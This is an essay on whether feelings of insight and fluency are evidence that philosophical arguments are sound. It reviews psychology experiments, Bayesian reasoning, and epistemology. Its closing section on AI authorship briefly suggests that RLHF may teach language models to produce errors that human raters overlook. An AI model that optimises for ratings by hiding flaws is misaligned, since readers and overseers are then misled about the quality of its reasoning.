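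If an aha signals that an idea fits what someone already knows, it can be no more reliable than that knowledge. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen observe that someone can become an expert in a conspiracy theory and then have intense ahas about it, each of which strengthens their belief. Philosophers face a milder version of this problem. Someone convinced that free will is compatible with determinism may have an aha on meeting an objection to the opposite view, and an opponent may have one on meeting the reply. The objection and the reply each fit what that person already thinks, but at least one of the two is wrong.

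Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen call it the "insight fallacy" when someone concludes that an idea is true solely because it came with an aha experience. Their example is the mathematician John Nash, who developed schizophrenia and believed that aliens were recruiting him to save the world. When asked why he believed this, he said that his ideas about supernatural beings "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did". They also describe Yitang Zhang, who proved a famous theorem about the gaps between prime numbers. Zhang was certain at once that his key idea would work, and then spent several months verifying it.

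Stories like Zhang's make felt insight seem more reliable than it is, because people retell the insights that survived months of checking. A mathematician whose idea failed on the second day has no reason to describe it in an interview. False insights may also be hard to give up. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen cite experiments by Mikael Hedne and others in which people who had an aha moment were less willing to accept a different solution.

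### False insights about magic tricks and anagrams

Danek and Wiley's students proposed 1,124 wrong explanations of the magic tricks and 654 correct ones. They gave 417 of the wrong explanations, or 37%, a higher aha rating than the average for correct explanations. More wrong explanations than correct ones therefore received these high ratings, unless more than about 64% of the correct explanations were also rated above that average.

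Danek and Wiley also found a hint that false insights feel different from correct ones. Relief helped predict the aha rating only for correct solutions, and surprise only for incorrect ones. But both relationships were weak, and each narrowly missed statistical significance for the other kind of solution. A person could hardly use such a slight difference to tell their own correct insights from false ones.

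These students produced their errors unprompted, which makes it hard to say what caused the false insights. Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, found a way to cause them deliberately. In their first experiment, 150 students studied lists of ten related words. One list, about gardening, included "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling". After each list they solved four anagrams, typed in their answers and said whether they had had an aha moment. One of the four anagrams was designed to suggest a wrong answer related to the list. After the gardening list, for example, it was ENDANGER, scrambled to look as much as possible like GARDENER.

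Students reported a false insight on 37% of the traps, compared with 7% to 9% of the other anagrams. This is partly because the traps were harder, so students gave more wrong answers. But wrong answers to the traps were also more likely to feel like insights. Based on the published solution rates, students had a false insight on about 44% of the traps they failed to solve, compared with 15% to 21% of the other anagrams they failed to solve.

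A second experiment, with 150 people recruited online, separated the effect of the word list from that of the misleading letter arrangement. The table shows how often the trap anagrams produced false insights.

| | Letters arranged to resemble the wrong word | Letters scrambled at random |
|---|---|---|
| After a list of related words | 24% | 12% |
| After a list of random words | 7% | 9% |

The list and the arrangement had an effect only together. Neither the difference between 12% and 9% nor the difference between 7% and 9% was statistically reliable. This fits the Eureka heuristic quite well, because people had the false insights when a wrong answer matched both what they were looking at and what they had just been thinking about.

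The mistaken critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument is similar. The slogan that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" prepares a reader to look for a hidden "ought", and premise 1 contains the word. In both cases an easy check would reveal the mistake, but the feeling of insight makes the check seem unnecessary. Counting letters shows that GARDENER has two Rs and one N, whereas ENDANGER has one R and two Ns, and rereading premise 1 shows that it reports a belief without asserting that the belief is true.

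False insights were again weaker on average than true ones, scoring 5.81 against 6.12 on a ten-point intensity scale in the first experiment (*d* = 0.22) and 5.43 against 6.06 in the second (*d* = 0.35). These differences are too small to help someone judge a single insight by its strength. Knowing about the problem is not enough either, since Grimmer, Tangen and colleagues (2023) found in *The illusion of insight* that detailed warnings reduced false insights but did not prevent them.

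### Attaching an aha to a statement

Even when a sudden insight is right, the feeling might mislead people if they transfer it to something else they are judging at the time. Dougal and Schooler found an effect of this kind on memory in *Discovery Misattribution*. After studying a list of words, people who solved an anagram were more likely to say that its solution had been on the list, whether or not it had.

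Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues adapted the method to judgments of truth in *The dark side of Eureka* (2020), an experiment with 300 participants. Participants unscrambled a word in a statement and then rated how true the statement was. Indiana Public Media (2023) gives the example "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". Participants rated statements as truer after an aha moment, and the smallest of the effects was *d* = 0.32. Matthew Warren, reporting on the study for the British Psychological Society, points out that this tendency can make people more likely to believe false information.

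The follow-up by Laukkonen and colleagues in 2022 comes closer to philosophy, because it used 15 claims that nobody can prove or disprove. Each trial went as follows:

1. The participant saw an incomplete claim, such as "Free will is a powerful ____", with an anagram of the missing word below it ("oinliusl").
2. They had 15 seconds to type in the solution.
3. They then saw the completed claim, "Free will is a powerful illusion", whether or not they had solved the anagram.
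4. They rated the claim from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true).
5. Finally, they said whether they had had an aha while working on the anagram.

Laukkonen and colleagues ran the experiment with 1,500 people and then repeated it with another 1,500. A control group rated the completed claims without any anagrams.

| Average truth rating | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| No anagram → anagram | 5.75 → 6.62 (*d* = 0.46) | 6.22 → 6.81 (*d* = 0.29) |
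| Anagram unsolved → solved | 6.45 → 7.06 (*d* = 0.16) | 6.69 → 7.09 (*d* = 0.13) |
| No aha → aha | 6.35 → 7.21 (*d* = 0.23) | 6.52 → 7.34 (*d* = 0.25) |
| No aha → aha, solved anagrams only | 6.29 → 7.28 (*d* = 0.23) | 6.45 → 7.29 (*d* = 0.23) |

The last row is the most relevant because it compares anagrams that people solved with an aha to anagrams they solved without one, so success at the puzzle cannot explain the difference. Belief in a claim about free will or justice was nearly a full point higher when people had an aha about the letters of a word, and the two samples gave almost the same result.

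The aha is only part of the explanation, though. Even when people in the anagram groups had no aha, they rated the claims higher than the control groups did, by 0.60 points in the first sample and 0.30 in the second. Some of this gap may be due to differences in who remained in each group. In the first sample, the analysis included 443 people with anagrams and 807 without.

It is also possible that belief produced the aha. Someone who already thinks that free will is an illusion can guess the missing word from the sentence, so the solution may well come to them more suddenly. They would also rate the claim as truer, even if the aha did not affect their judgment. Laukkonen and colleagues looked for something like this and found that the most believable claims did not produce more ahas than the least believable ones. But because this result compares different claims, it does not rule out that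 the people who agreed with any given claim had more ahas than those who did not.

In a second experiment, Laukkonen and colleagues tested whether the aha has to coincide with the claim to affect its rating. They recruited 1,564 people and included 676 in the analysis. One group followed the original procedure, with hints to make the anagrams easier. Another solved each anagram separately and saw the claim ten seconds later. In the original procedure, participants rated claims 7.54 on average after an aha and 6.60 without one (*d* = 0.23). The effect nearly vanished with the delay, when the ratings were 6.20 and 6.02 (*d* = 0.03).

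This difference between the groups was statistically significant over all anagrams but not among solved anagrams alone (*p* = 0.32). Among those, the aha added 0.72 points in the original procedure and 0.24 after a delay, which is in the expected direction but could easily be chance. Participants in the delay group also solved each anagram without seeing the sentence it belonged to, so their beliefs about free will could not help them find the word. The aha effect would therefore have shrunk even if belief had produced the ahas in the original procedure.

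Claims seemed truer when people had just worked on the missing word than in any other condition, by about one point on average (*d* of about 0.5). This is better evidence of cause and effect because Laukkonen and colleagues assigned people to the conditions at random, although many dropped out. It suggests that leaving a gap for readers to fill can make a claim more convincing, but it is less clear how much of this effect is due to the aha moment.

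A recent memory experiment supports the idea that the aha itself affects judgment. In *The role of revelation in the revelation effect in episodic recognition* (Peynircioğlu, Wong and Tatz, 2026), 40 participants studied a list of words and then decided whether each test word had been on it. Some test words appeared as anagrams, which participants had to solve first. They said "yes" to 71.9% of the words they unscrambled with an aha, 49.2% of those they unscrambled without one and 51.4% of the words that appeared normally. After an aha, they said "yes" more often both to words they had studied and to words they had not (56% of unstudied words, compared with 35% when they appeared normally).

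In a second experiment, the anagrams were of words unrelated to the test word, so familiarity with the test word could not have caused the aha. The bias again appeared only after an aha. Both experiments tested memory rather than judgments of truth, and the first was small, but they make it more plausible that people transfer the feeling from one thing to another.

### What people go by when they report an aha

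If people can attribute an aha from an anagram to a claim about free will, they cannot have direct access to what the feeling is about. Wiley and Miller propose that people also lack direct access to how they reached a solution. On this view, people infer their aha ratings from several cues, such as how pleased they are and how quickly the solution came, and only some of these cues are related to restructuring.

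They tested this on 377 students with four puzzles that usually mislead people at first. In one, students had to turn a triangle of ten coins upside down by moving only three of them. In two others, they had to correct an equation made of matchsticks by moving one match. The students described the first move they thought of, had up to three minutes to find a solution, and then rated from 1 to 5 how much the solution had felt like an aha moment.

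Correct solutions again received higher ratings than incorrect ones, by 0.4 to 1.35 points depending on the puzzle. This extends the correctness effect to new puzzles, although correctness accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the ratings. Students whose first move was already correct gave the highest ratings. If ahas came from restructuring, the highest ratings should have come from students who began with a wrong move and later found the right approach. On the matchstick puzzles, students who had changed their approach and succeeded reported no stronger ahas than those who had failed.

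A simpler explanation for the result is that students who described a correct first move had already more or less solved the puzzle, because a move counted as correct only if they named exactly the objects that the solution required. They may have restructured the puzzle in the seconds before describing the move, which Wiley and Miller acknowledge they cannot rule out. Wiley and Miller also gave the students no definition of an aha moment, so some may have just rated how pleased they were.

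Evidence from other methods is mixed. In several experiments, Amory Danek and others repeatedly asked people which parts of a problem seemed important. People had stronger ahas when their view of the problem changed suddenly than when it changed gradually. Other researchers who tracked progress in similar ways found no such connection. Restructuring probably produces some ahas, but a person cannot tell from the feeling alone that restructuring has happened.

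If people infer an aha from cues such as speed and pleasure, false insights are easier to understand. An objection can come to mind quickly and please the person who thought of it even when it is wrong. Wiley and Miller note that people report more ahas when something irrelevant suddenly makes a solution easier to process or improves their mood. A well-turned phrase or a well-timed joke in an essay might do the same.

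### Insights that an author supplies

People can have an aha when they solve a puzzle themselves or when someone gives them the answer, as an author usually does for a reader. Kizilirmak, Gallisch and colleagues (2021), in *Insight is not always the same*, use the term "induced insight" for suddenly understanding a solution that somebody else has provided. They describe earlier research in which people had the strongest ahas when they tried a problem, failed and then saw the answer. Ahas were weaker when people simply read the solution, and weakest when they found it themselves.

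The problems that people failed to solve were presumably harder, which may explain part of this. Still, it suggests that an author can strengthen the reader's aha by presenting a puzzle and letting the reader struggle with it before giving the answer. Philosophers often write this way. A paper may begin with a paradox, show that the obvious responses fail and then introduce a distinction that makes the difficulty disappear. The reader's relief depends on how well the author has set up the difficulty, and a false distinction could produce the same relief.

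Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues (2024), in *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty*, gave 160 Russian speakers a set of rebuses, which are puzzles that encode an expression visually. In English, for example, "KNOW LEDGE" would stand for a gap in knowledge. Participants rated the difficulty of each rebus within five seconds of seeing it, and again after solving it or seeing the answer. The stronger their aha, the more their difficulty rating fell. Moroshkina and colleagues think the aha comes from a sudden, unexpected gain in ease.

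In an earlier study by the same group, people who had an aha moment when shown an answer were less likely to call the problem difficult. Moroshkina and colleagues compare this with the feeling of having known something all along. A reader who has this feeling may credit themselves with a conclusion the author led them to, and trust it as they would one of their own. They may also forget that the author chose which considerations they saw.

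People solving a problem themselves often get stuck if they have the wrong view of it, and getting stuck is a sign that something is wrong. Readers are less likely to get stuck on a mistaken view, because the author has chosen a problem and a solution that fit each other. If an aha experience signals fit, as the Eureka heuristic suggests, a reader will have one when the solution fits the problem as the author describes it, even if that description is wrong. In philosophy, it is often harder to tell whether the description is correct than whether the solution fits it.

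Research on insight has come fairly close to studying how people read, but not how they read arguments. Wiley and Miller mention studies of aha experiences when analogies prompt conceptual change and when people make sense of "garden path" sentences, which mislead readers about their grammar. In "The old man the boats", for example, "man" is a verb. A reader who understands such a sentence can confirm their interpretation by rereading it, but rereading would not settle whether an analogy between abortion and unplugging oneself from a violinist is good.

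*The Memory Superiority Effect of Induced Insight in Semantic Versus Perceptual Levels* (2026) uses a task that comes closer to reading an argument. Participants see riddles with proposed solutions, only some of which fit. The researchers predicted that people would feel a stronger aha when they understood how a fitting solution worked than when they could find no connection between a riddle and an unsuitable solution. A persuasive bad argument would be a third case, in which the solution does not fit but the reader sees a connection anyway.

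## When a feeling counts as evidence that an argument is sound

Ease of reading and felt insight can accompany mistakes, but that alone does not rule them out as evidence, since people sensibly trust their eyes despite occasional errors. A feeling is evidence for an argument if it accompanies sound arguments more often than unsound ones, and the larger the difference, the more confidence it should add. Most experiments on ease cannot measure this difference, because psychologists make true and false statements equally easy to read in order to isolate the effect of ease. Outside the laboratory, true statements might tend to be easier to read than false ones.

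### The case for trusting ease

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, argue that people are justified in using ease of processing as a cue to truth because it leads to true beliefs more often than chance. Their standard comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces true beliefs often enough. Goldman wanted the required share to be high, but Reber and Unkelbach ask only that it exceed chance, which they put at 50% for statements that are either true or false.

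They calculate this share with Bayes' theorem, the rule for working out how probable something is in the light of new evidence:

P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

Here P(true | easy) is the probability that a statement is true if it is easy to process, P(easy | true) is the probability that a true statement is easy, and P(true) is the share of statements that are true. Reber and Unkelbach consider only statements that a person has met before, and assume that meeting them makes true and false ones equally easy to process, provided the person does not know which are true. P(easy | true) and P(easy | false) are then equal and cancel, which leaves P(true | easy) = P(true). So if most of the statements someone has met are true, most of the easy ones are too.

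The mathematics is right, but ease contributes nothing to the result. In Reber and Unkelbach's example, 90% of repeated statements are true, and people call 60% of repeated statements true, a figure based on an experiment with 71 students. Their judgments are then correct 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%, of the time. That beats chance, but people who answered "true" every time, however easy or hard each statement felt, would be correct 90% of the time.

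Ease is more useful for distinguishing statements a person has encountered from the many they haven't. Reber and Unkelbach give an example from one of their reviewers that covers all possible statements. In it, one statement in a thousand is true, and a third of the true statements feel easy, compared with one in a thousand of the false ones. An easy statement then has about a 25% chance of being true. The feeling of ease is very strong evidence here because it makes a statement 250 times as probable, but it isn't enough to justify belief, since about three in four easy statements are still false.

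### Whether the case extends to philosophy

Reber and Unkelbach argue that most statements people encounter are true, though they have no direct measurements of this. There is one correct figure for the height of the Great Pyramid and any number of wrong ones, so people should come across the correct one more often. Speakers also generally try to say what they believe. Some reference works contain few errors; a study of cancer information on Wikipedia and a professional site found inaccuracies below 2%.

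This is fairly convincing for geography or medicine but much less so for philosophy. People repeat the correct height of the pyramid because somebody measured it and everyone else can look it up. Nobody can look up whether free will is compatible with determinism, so philosophers keep repeating both answers. They are usually sincere, but that makes them good sources only if they are in a position to know. If an anthology pairs every argument with one for the opposite conclusion, at most half of its arguments are sound, because two arguments with contradictory conclusions cannot both be sound.

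A reader who sees mostly true statements could still see mostly unsound arguments. Suppose each premise of an argument has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. The premises are then all true in 81% of two-premise arguments, but in only 48% of seven-premise arguments. Some of those arguments will also be invalid.

Reber and Unkelbach add that true statements fit together, and that people can sense this. They cite experiments in which people found three related words easier to process than three unrelated ones, even without noticing the relation. If a set of claims is inconsistent, at least one of them is false, so difficulty fitting claims together may be a useful warning. But consistency alone proves little, since a determinist who denies moral responsibility and one who affirms it can both hold consistent views. A student who knows either view well will find its claims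 easy to process.

Reber and Unkelbach are cautious about beliefs that nobody can test against an outside standard. Their example is Christine de Pizan, whose 1405 book about women's role in society was strikingly modern, but who took monarchy for granted because it was the only form of government in the world she knew. They suggest that people learn to trust ease of processing when judging ordinary facts, then apply the habit to beliefs like this, where it is harder to justify. Moral and political arguments may well rest on such a belief, and whoever makes the argument is unlikely to defend a premise that nobody around them questions.

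Someone who trusts the feeling of ease could accept all this and make a weaker claim. Even if most philosophical arguments are unsound, the feeling that an argument is right is still evidence that it is sound, as long as sound arguments feel right more often than unsound ones.

### How much confidence the feeling should add

The likelihood ratio measures how strong such evidence is. When an argument feels right, the ratio is the share of sound arguments that feel right divided by the share of unsound arguments that feel right. Multiplying the odds that an argument is sound by this ratio gives the new odds. The percentages that follow are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured them for philosophical arguments.

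Suppose a reader faces 100 arguments, 50 of them sound. Suppose also that sound arguments feel right 80% of the time and unsound ones 40% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. Then 40 sound arguments and 20 unsound ones feel right, so an argument that feels right has a 40 in 60 chance of being sound, or 67%.

| Share of arguments that are sound | Sound ones that feel right | Unsound ones that feel right | Likelihood ratio | Chance of soundness if it feels right | Chance of soundness if it does not |
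|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% | 25% |
| 20% | 80% | 40% | 2 | 33% | 8% |
| 50% | 80% | 75% | 1.07 | 52% | 44% |

In the second row, the feeling is as informative as in the first, but an argument that feels right is still probably unsound because so few of the arguments are sound. In the third row, the feeling provides almost no evidence, although sound arguments feel right as often as before. A reader who remembers only how often sound arguments felt right would not notice the problem. They would also need to know how often unsound arguments felt right, and they may never have found out which ones were unsound.

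The last column shows that the absence of the feeling can be more informative than its presence. In the first row, the odds that an argument is sound double if it feels right and fall to a third if it doesn't. Readers whose feelings follow this pattern should give more weight to a sense that something is wrong than to a sense that all is well.

Puzzles give some idea of real ratios. In the larger of the two anagram samples, the ratio for an aha was about 3, but this is inflated because people left some of the other anagrams unanswered. In the experiment by Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues, the ratio for judging unfamiliar trivia "true" was only 1.07.

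The ratio can also fall below 1, so that feeling sure becomes a sign of error. Nagel (2011), in *Intuitions and Experiments*, describes two early experiments by the psychologist Asher Koriat. Participants guessed which of two words in a language they did not know meant, for example, "deep" and which meant "shallow", then rated how sure they were. In the first experiment, participants were right on 53% of the guesses they were least sure of and 66% of those they were most sure of. In the second, Koriat separated the word pairs that most people matched correctly from those that most people got wrong. More confident guesses were right more often than less confident ones on the first kind of pair (80% versus 70%), but less often on the second (24% versus 34%).

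The participants could not tell which kind of pair they were looking at. Confidence may have seemed informative in the first experiment only because pairs that people tended to get right outnumbered the misleading ones three to one. Philosophers work with a less favourable mix because they seek out paradoxes. In a paradox, every premise and step seems right but the conclusion seems false, so at least one strong feeling must be mistaken.

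### Arguments chosen because they feel right

Now suppose an author writes ten independent drafts of each argument and shows the reader one that feels right, if there is one. Given the figures in the first row, each draft of an unsound argument has a 60% chance of not feeling right, so the chance that none of the ten feels right is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The author will therefore find a draft that feels right for 99.4% of unsound arguments.

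| Drafts written | Sound arguments with a draft that feels right | Unsound arguments with a draft that feels right | Likelihood ratio | Chance of soundness, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 96% | 64% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 99% | 78% | 1.27 | 56% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 92% | 1.08 | 52% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 99.4% | 1.01 | 50% |

If a text is the best of ten drafts, a reader's feeling that its argument is sound is almost no evidence that it is. The strength of this evidence depends on how many drafts the author rejected, which the reader cannot tell from the text because a lucky first draft could have exactly the same words.

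The calculation assumes that drafts are independent, which real drafts are not. Suppose that half of all unsound arguments have a flaw so obvious that no draft feels right, while drafts of the other half feel right 80% of the time. A single draft of an unsound argument still feels right 40% of the time on average. But ten drafts now produce a version that feels right for only half of the unsound arguments, so the likelihood ratio stays at 2. Rewriting makes the feeling less informative only to the extent that it can hide flaws. Real drafts presumably fall between these two cases, since a writer can hide a doubtful premise more easily than a contradiction between the first line and the last.

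This kind of selection can be honest. A writer revises the paragraph that friends found unconvincing, a lecturer keeps the examples that audiences liked, and a company may train a language model towards answers that people rate highly. By contrast, an author who drops a draft because she has found a counterexample to its second premise makes the surviving argument more likely to be sound. Most revision probably involves both kinds of selection, and a reader who knows only that a text went through ten drafts cannot tell which predominated.

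### Phenomenal conservatism

Suppose one reader sees a typical argument and another sees the most convincing of ten drafts, without knowing it was selected. They find the arguments equally convincing. A reliabilist would say that the first reader may be justified in believing the conclusion while the second is not, because the second reader's feeling comes from a less reliable source. Michael Huemer would treat the two readers alike, because he defends phenomenal conservatism, the view that a person has at least some justification for believing whatever seems true to them unless they have a reason to doubt it.

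Huemer explains in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* that "seems" covers more than what people see. It can seem to someone that they ate a tomatillo cake yesterday, that nothing can be completely blue and red at once, or that a conclusion must be true given certain premises. Huemer argues that if two claims seem equally worthy of belief in every respect, nobody could coherently accept one and refuse the other "for no apparent reason".

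One objection is that fallacious arguments can seem good, and many philosophers hold that a belief based on a fallacious inference is never justified. Huemer replies that someone who can find no defect in an inference would have no rational way to explain refusing its conclusion. On this view, a reader who accepts the mistaken critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument has some justification until they think of the person who believes that the earth is flat. That seems a fair account of why the reader is not to blame, but it doesn't help them avoid the mistake. They could also explain a refusal by saying they have not yet looked for a defect.

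Laurence BonJour and others object that people need a reason to think their appearances are reliable before relying on them. Huemer answers that this leads to an endless regress, because any evidence of reliability would itself need evidence that it was reliable. In *Compassionate phenomenal conservatism* (2007), Huemer argues that the demand is either easy to meet or unfair. This is a good reply to someone who distrusts every appearance equally, but it is less effective against someone who trusts their eyes and has a specific reason to doubt that a feeling about an argument is any guide to its soundness.

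In *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism*, Smithies accepts that seemings give some justification but denies that all justification comes from them. He also thinks that only perceptual experiences and perceptual memories present the world in the way a seeming must. If he is right, finding an argument convincing does not count as a seeming, unlike seeing a cat on the couch, so Huemer's principle does not apply to it.

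### Whether the experiments are a reason for doubt

Under Huemer's principle, a feeling counts as evidence only until the person has a reason to doubt it, which philosophers call a defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that what seems true is false, as when a stick looks bent in water but feels straight. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the appearance is unreliable, whether or not it is correct. For example, someone who learns that a red-looking object is under red light can no longer tell its colour by looking, but has no evidence that it isn't red. Experiments on ease and insight do not show that any particular argument is unsound, so at most they are undercutting defeaters.

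Gilbert Plumer argues that what readers find believable about the characters in psychologically rich novels is true of real people. Gjesdal and Weinberg reply that research on processing fluency and the illusion of explanatory depth suggests a character's psychology could seem believable for reasons other than being true of real people.

However, someone who knows about the experiments knows that such feelings are sometimes misleading, but not which ones. Reber and Unkelbach discuss how people often guess that a city they recognise is larger than one they do not, which works because newspapers write more about large cities. People do not do this when they know that they recognise a city for some other reason, such as the nuclear accident at Chernobyl. A reader who finds an essay convincing rarely knows so precisely where the feeling came from.

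General knowledge of this kind should therefore weaken the feeling as evidence without cancelling it. Suppose sound arguments of the sort a reader is evaluating feel right 80% of the time, and the reader thinks the rate for unsound ones is equally likely to be 40% or 75%. The average is 57.5%, which lowers the likelihood ratio from 2 to about 1.4. A 50% chance that the argument is sound then rises to 58%, compared with 67% if the reader knew the rate was 40%, or 52% if they knew it was 75%. If the reader later learns that the author tested a dozen versions on an audience and kept the favourite, they should reduce their confidence further.

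The case against trusting this feeling does not defeat itself, though a critic might object that it is also an argument and presumably feels right to those who accept it. Researchers learned about the effect of ease by comparing people's ratings of repeated and new statements, and those ratings could have come out the same. Someone can rely on those results while doubting a feeling about free will that no result could contradict.

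A more serious worry is that the doubt might apply too widely. Moretti, in *Antiscepticism and Easy Justification*, argues that merely reflecting on a seeming can remove the justification it gives. If so, readers who ask whether an argument only seems right may already need other support for it, whatever the experiments show.

In *A New Theory of Intuition*, Paget-Woods (2020) argues that some of the intuitions philosophers use as evidence are feelings of rightness or error, which arise from features of a person's thinking such as its fluency. Such an intuition would be evidence about how the person was thinking, and only indirectly about the question. He suggests that it might even be evidence against the claim that feels right, because biased reasoning is especially prone to feel right. This would follow only if people felt surer after bad reasoning than after good. In the syllogism experiments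 by Stewart and colleagues, students felt slightly surer of correct answers than of incorrect ones, so in general the feeling seems to be weak evidence in favour of the claim. Paget-Woods's suggestion would be right in cases like Koriat's misleading word pairs.

### Feelings about the steps of an argument

Shea is more optimistic in *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*. He proposes that people have a feeling about the step from premises to a conclusion, separate from their feeling about whether the conclusion is true. Suppose that if a card is green at the top, it is red at the bottom. Most people conclude without hesitation that a card with a green top has a red bottom. The inference that a card without a red bottom has no green top is equally valid but feels less secure. Shea also discusses Paul Boghossian's example of a gloomy man who thinks "I'm having so much fun" and at once finds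 himself thinking of all the suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but the man does not feel that the second follows from it.

Shea thinks that experience adjusts this feeling. A step feels less reliable after it leads to contradictions, creates expectations that turn out wrong, or gets bad reactions from other people. For example, philosophy students learn that it leads to contradictions to infer that, whenever something has a property, there is a set of exactly the things that have it. The inference seems harmless at first, but students make it more warily after learning this. Shea concludes that the feeling probably tracks reliability "not very well, but well enough to be useful".

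That verdict rests largely on research into perception and memory, where people often find out whether they were right. Shea also cites studies in which valid inferences felt more right than invalid ones, but the work on matching wording makes it doubtful how much of that difference was due to validity. Two of his three kinds of experience are scarce in philosophy. People find contradictions only occasionally, and conclusions about moral responsibility rarely lead them to expect anything that events could prove wrong.

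That leaves the reactions of other people, which Shea thinks may matter most. Suppose a student says that someone could not have done otherwise and so was not responsible. Teachers who are incompatibilists, who think that determinism rules out responsibility, will probably nod, while compatibilists will probably ask her why that follows. After a few years, the same step could feel quite different to students taught by the two groups.

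Koriat's research suggests a further reason why the feeling might track agreement. In his model, as Nagel explains it, people answer a two-option question by bringing a handful of considerations to mind. They give the answer that most of these favour, and feel surer the more one-sided the handful is. Suppose that three quarters of the considerations someone could think of favour "yes", and that they think of seven. At least six will favour "yes" about 45% of the time, but "no" only about 0.1% of the time. A strong feeling is therefore good evidence of which way the person's whole stock of considerations leans. People with a similar education have a similar stock, so they will tend to share the feeling even if the stock is misleading. When five colleagues from the same department all find an argument convincing, their agreement is much weaker evidence than five independent tests would be.

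Nagel defends intuitions about whether a person in a story knows something or merely believes it. She points out that people also share visual illusions, yet nobody concludes that eyesight is worthless. In her view, these intuitions come from the everyday ability to work out what others think and know, and people find out when their predictions about others fail. This defence is reasonable for intuitions about knowledge, but it does not obviously extend to feelings about whether an "ought" can follow from an "is", because nobody's behaviour depends on the answer in a way that others could predict and observe.

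### When the feeling carries weight

Feedback is the best-studied condition for trusting an intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein tried to reconcile research on errors of judgment with research on skilled professionals. They agreed that the quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback must be immediate and accurate.

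Logic students can get feedback like this from exercises, and Shea cites evidence that they become better judges of their own accuracy. Professional philosophers get a different kind of feedback, from referees and seminar audiences, and may well develop a good feeling for which arguments will survive discussion. This feeling is useful, but it is evidence of soundness only if sound arguments survive discussion more often than unsound ones.

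Feedback also helps only with arguments similar to the ones it was given on. A teacher may have learned from a thousand homework exercises that proofs with a certain structure are usually correct. If a colleague then shows her a famous fallacy with the same structure, her feeling that it is sound will mislead her, because the colleague did not pick the example at random. She also needs a rough idea of what share of arguments of that kind are sound. A feeling that raises the probability that an argument is sound from 50% to 67% would raise it from 20% to only 33%.

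Finally, for the feeling to count as evidence, nobody should have chosen the argument *because* it feels right. Readers can sometimes judge this from the setting. A colleague's first thought over lunch has probably gone through less selection than the opening chapter of a bestseller. Readers can also do the selecting themselves. Someone who spends a week on the free will problem may consider dozens of ideas and forget the ones that never felt promising, so the idea that finally produces an aha has been selected for how it feels.

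A lecturer marking routine logic homework comes close to meeting all three conditions. She has seen hundreds of similar proofs and found out which ones worked, the new proofs are much like the earlier ones, and most of the students were trying to get the answer right rather than to persuade her. If a proof feels right to her, it probably is. Someone reading a celebrated defence of compatibilism is in a much worse position, because they have never been able to check their feelings about free will against known answers, and the essay may be famous partly because it feels convincing.

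## What changes when the author is an AI system

A reader who cannot check the argument in an essay on free will can still notice how carefully the essay is written. Careful writing used to take time, and someone who spent a month on an essay probably spent part of that month looking for objections. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce polished text in seconds, so polish is now weaker evidence that the author looked for objections, even if the models' arguments are as good as anyone's.

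The way developers train these models may also affect which mistakes their arguments contain. Most chatbots go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. If people overlook certain errors, they will give high ratings to answers that contain them, and training may then make such errors more common. RLHF may therefore make mistakes harder to spot. The evidence for this is considerably weaker than the evidence that polished writing is less informative about its author when it takes little effort to produce.

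### Polish as a lost signal

Economists call an action a signal if it reveals something about a person because it is harder for some people than for others. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, a degree can show employers that someone is able even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as earning it would have been too much trouble for less able people. A well-written job application could work the same way.

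Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, and ChatGPT was released near the middle of that period. They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely each one addressed the particular job and partly on general qualities such as clear English. The data also include how long most freelancers took between opening the job post and applying.

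Before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on their proposals wrote better ones, and the same person's proposals were also better when they took longer. Hired freelancers who had taken longer were also more likely to complete the job successfully. Employers seem to have relied on this pattern. Raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation increased the freelancer's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the price by $26.

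From late March 2024 onwards, the same improvement was worth only about $15. The average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5, but a high score no longer predicted that the freelancer would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that took less time scored higher.

When Galdin and Silbert separated the two parts of the score, they found no clear sign that employers valued general writing quality, even before ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, employers lost evidence that an applicant had read the job description and thought about it. The nearest equivalent in philosophy may be an essay that answers the exact objection a critic raised. Such an essay used to be evidence that its author had understood the objection, but a language model can now produce one too.

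Galdin and Silbert also used their pre-ChatGPT data to simulate a market in which employers learn nothing from proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures describe an extreme case that nobody has observed, since employers in 2024 still gave proposals some weight.

*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved the cover letters of weaker applicants most and made letters less informative overall. The improvements did not lead to more interviews, because they were mainly in standardised passages that mattered little to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good letters written by people more highly.

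*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar levelling in political writing. In the study, 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs on political proposals and then edited an AI-written version until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, raters judged the AI versions 9.5 points clearer and their writers 7.8 points more confident.

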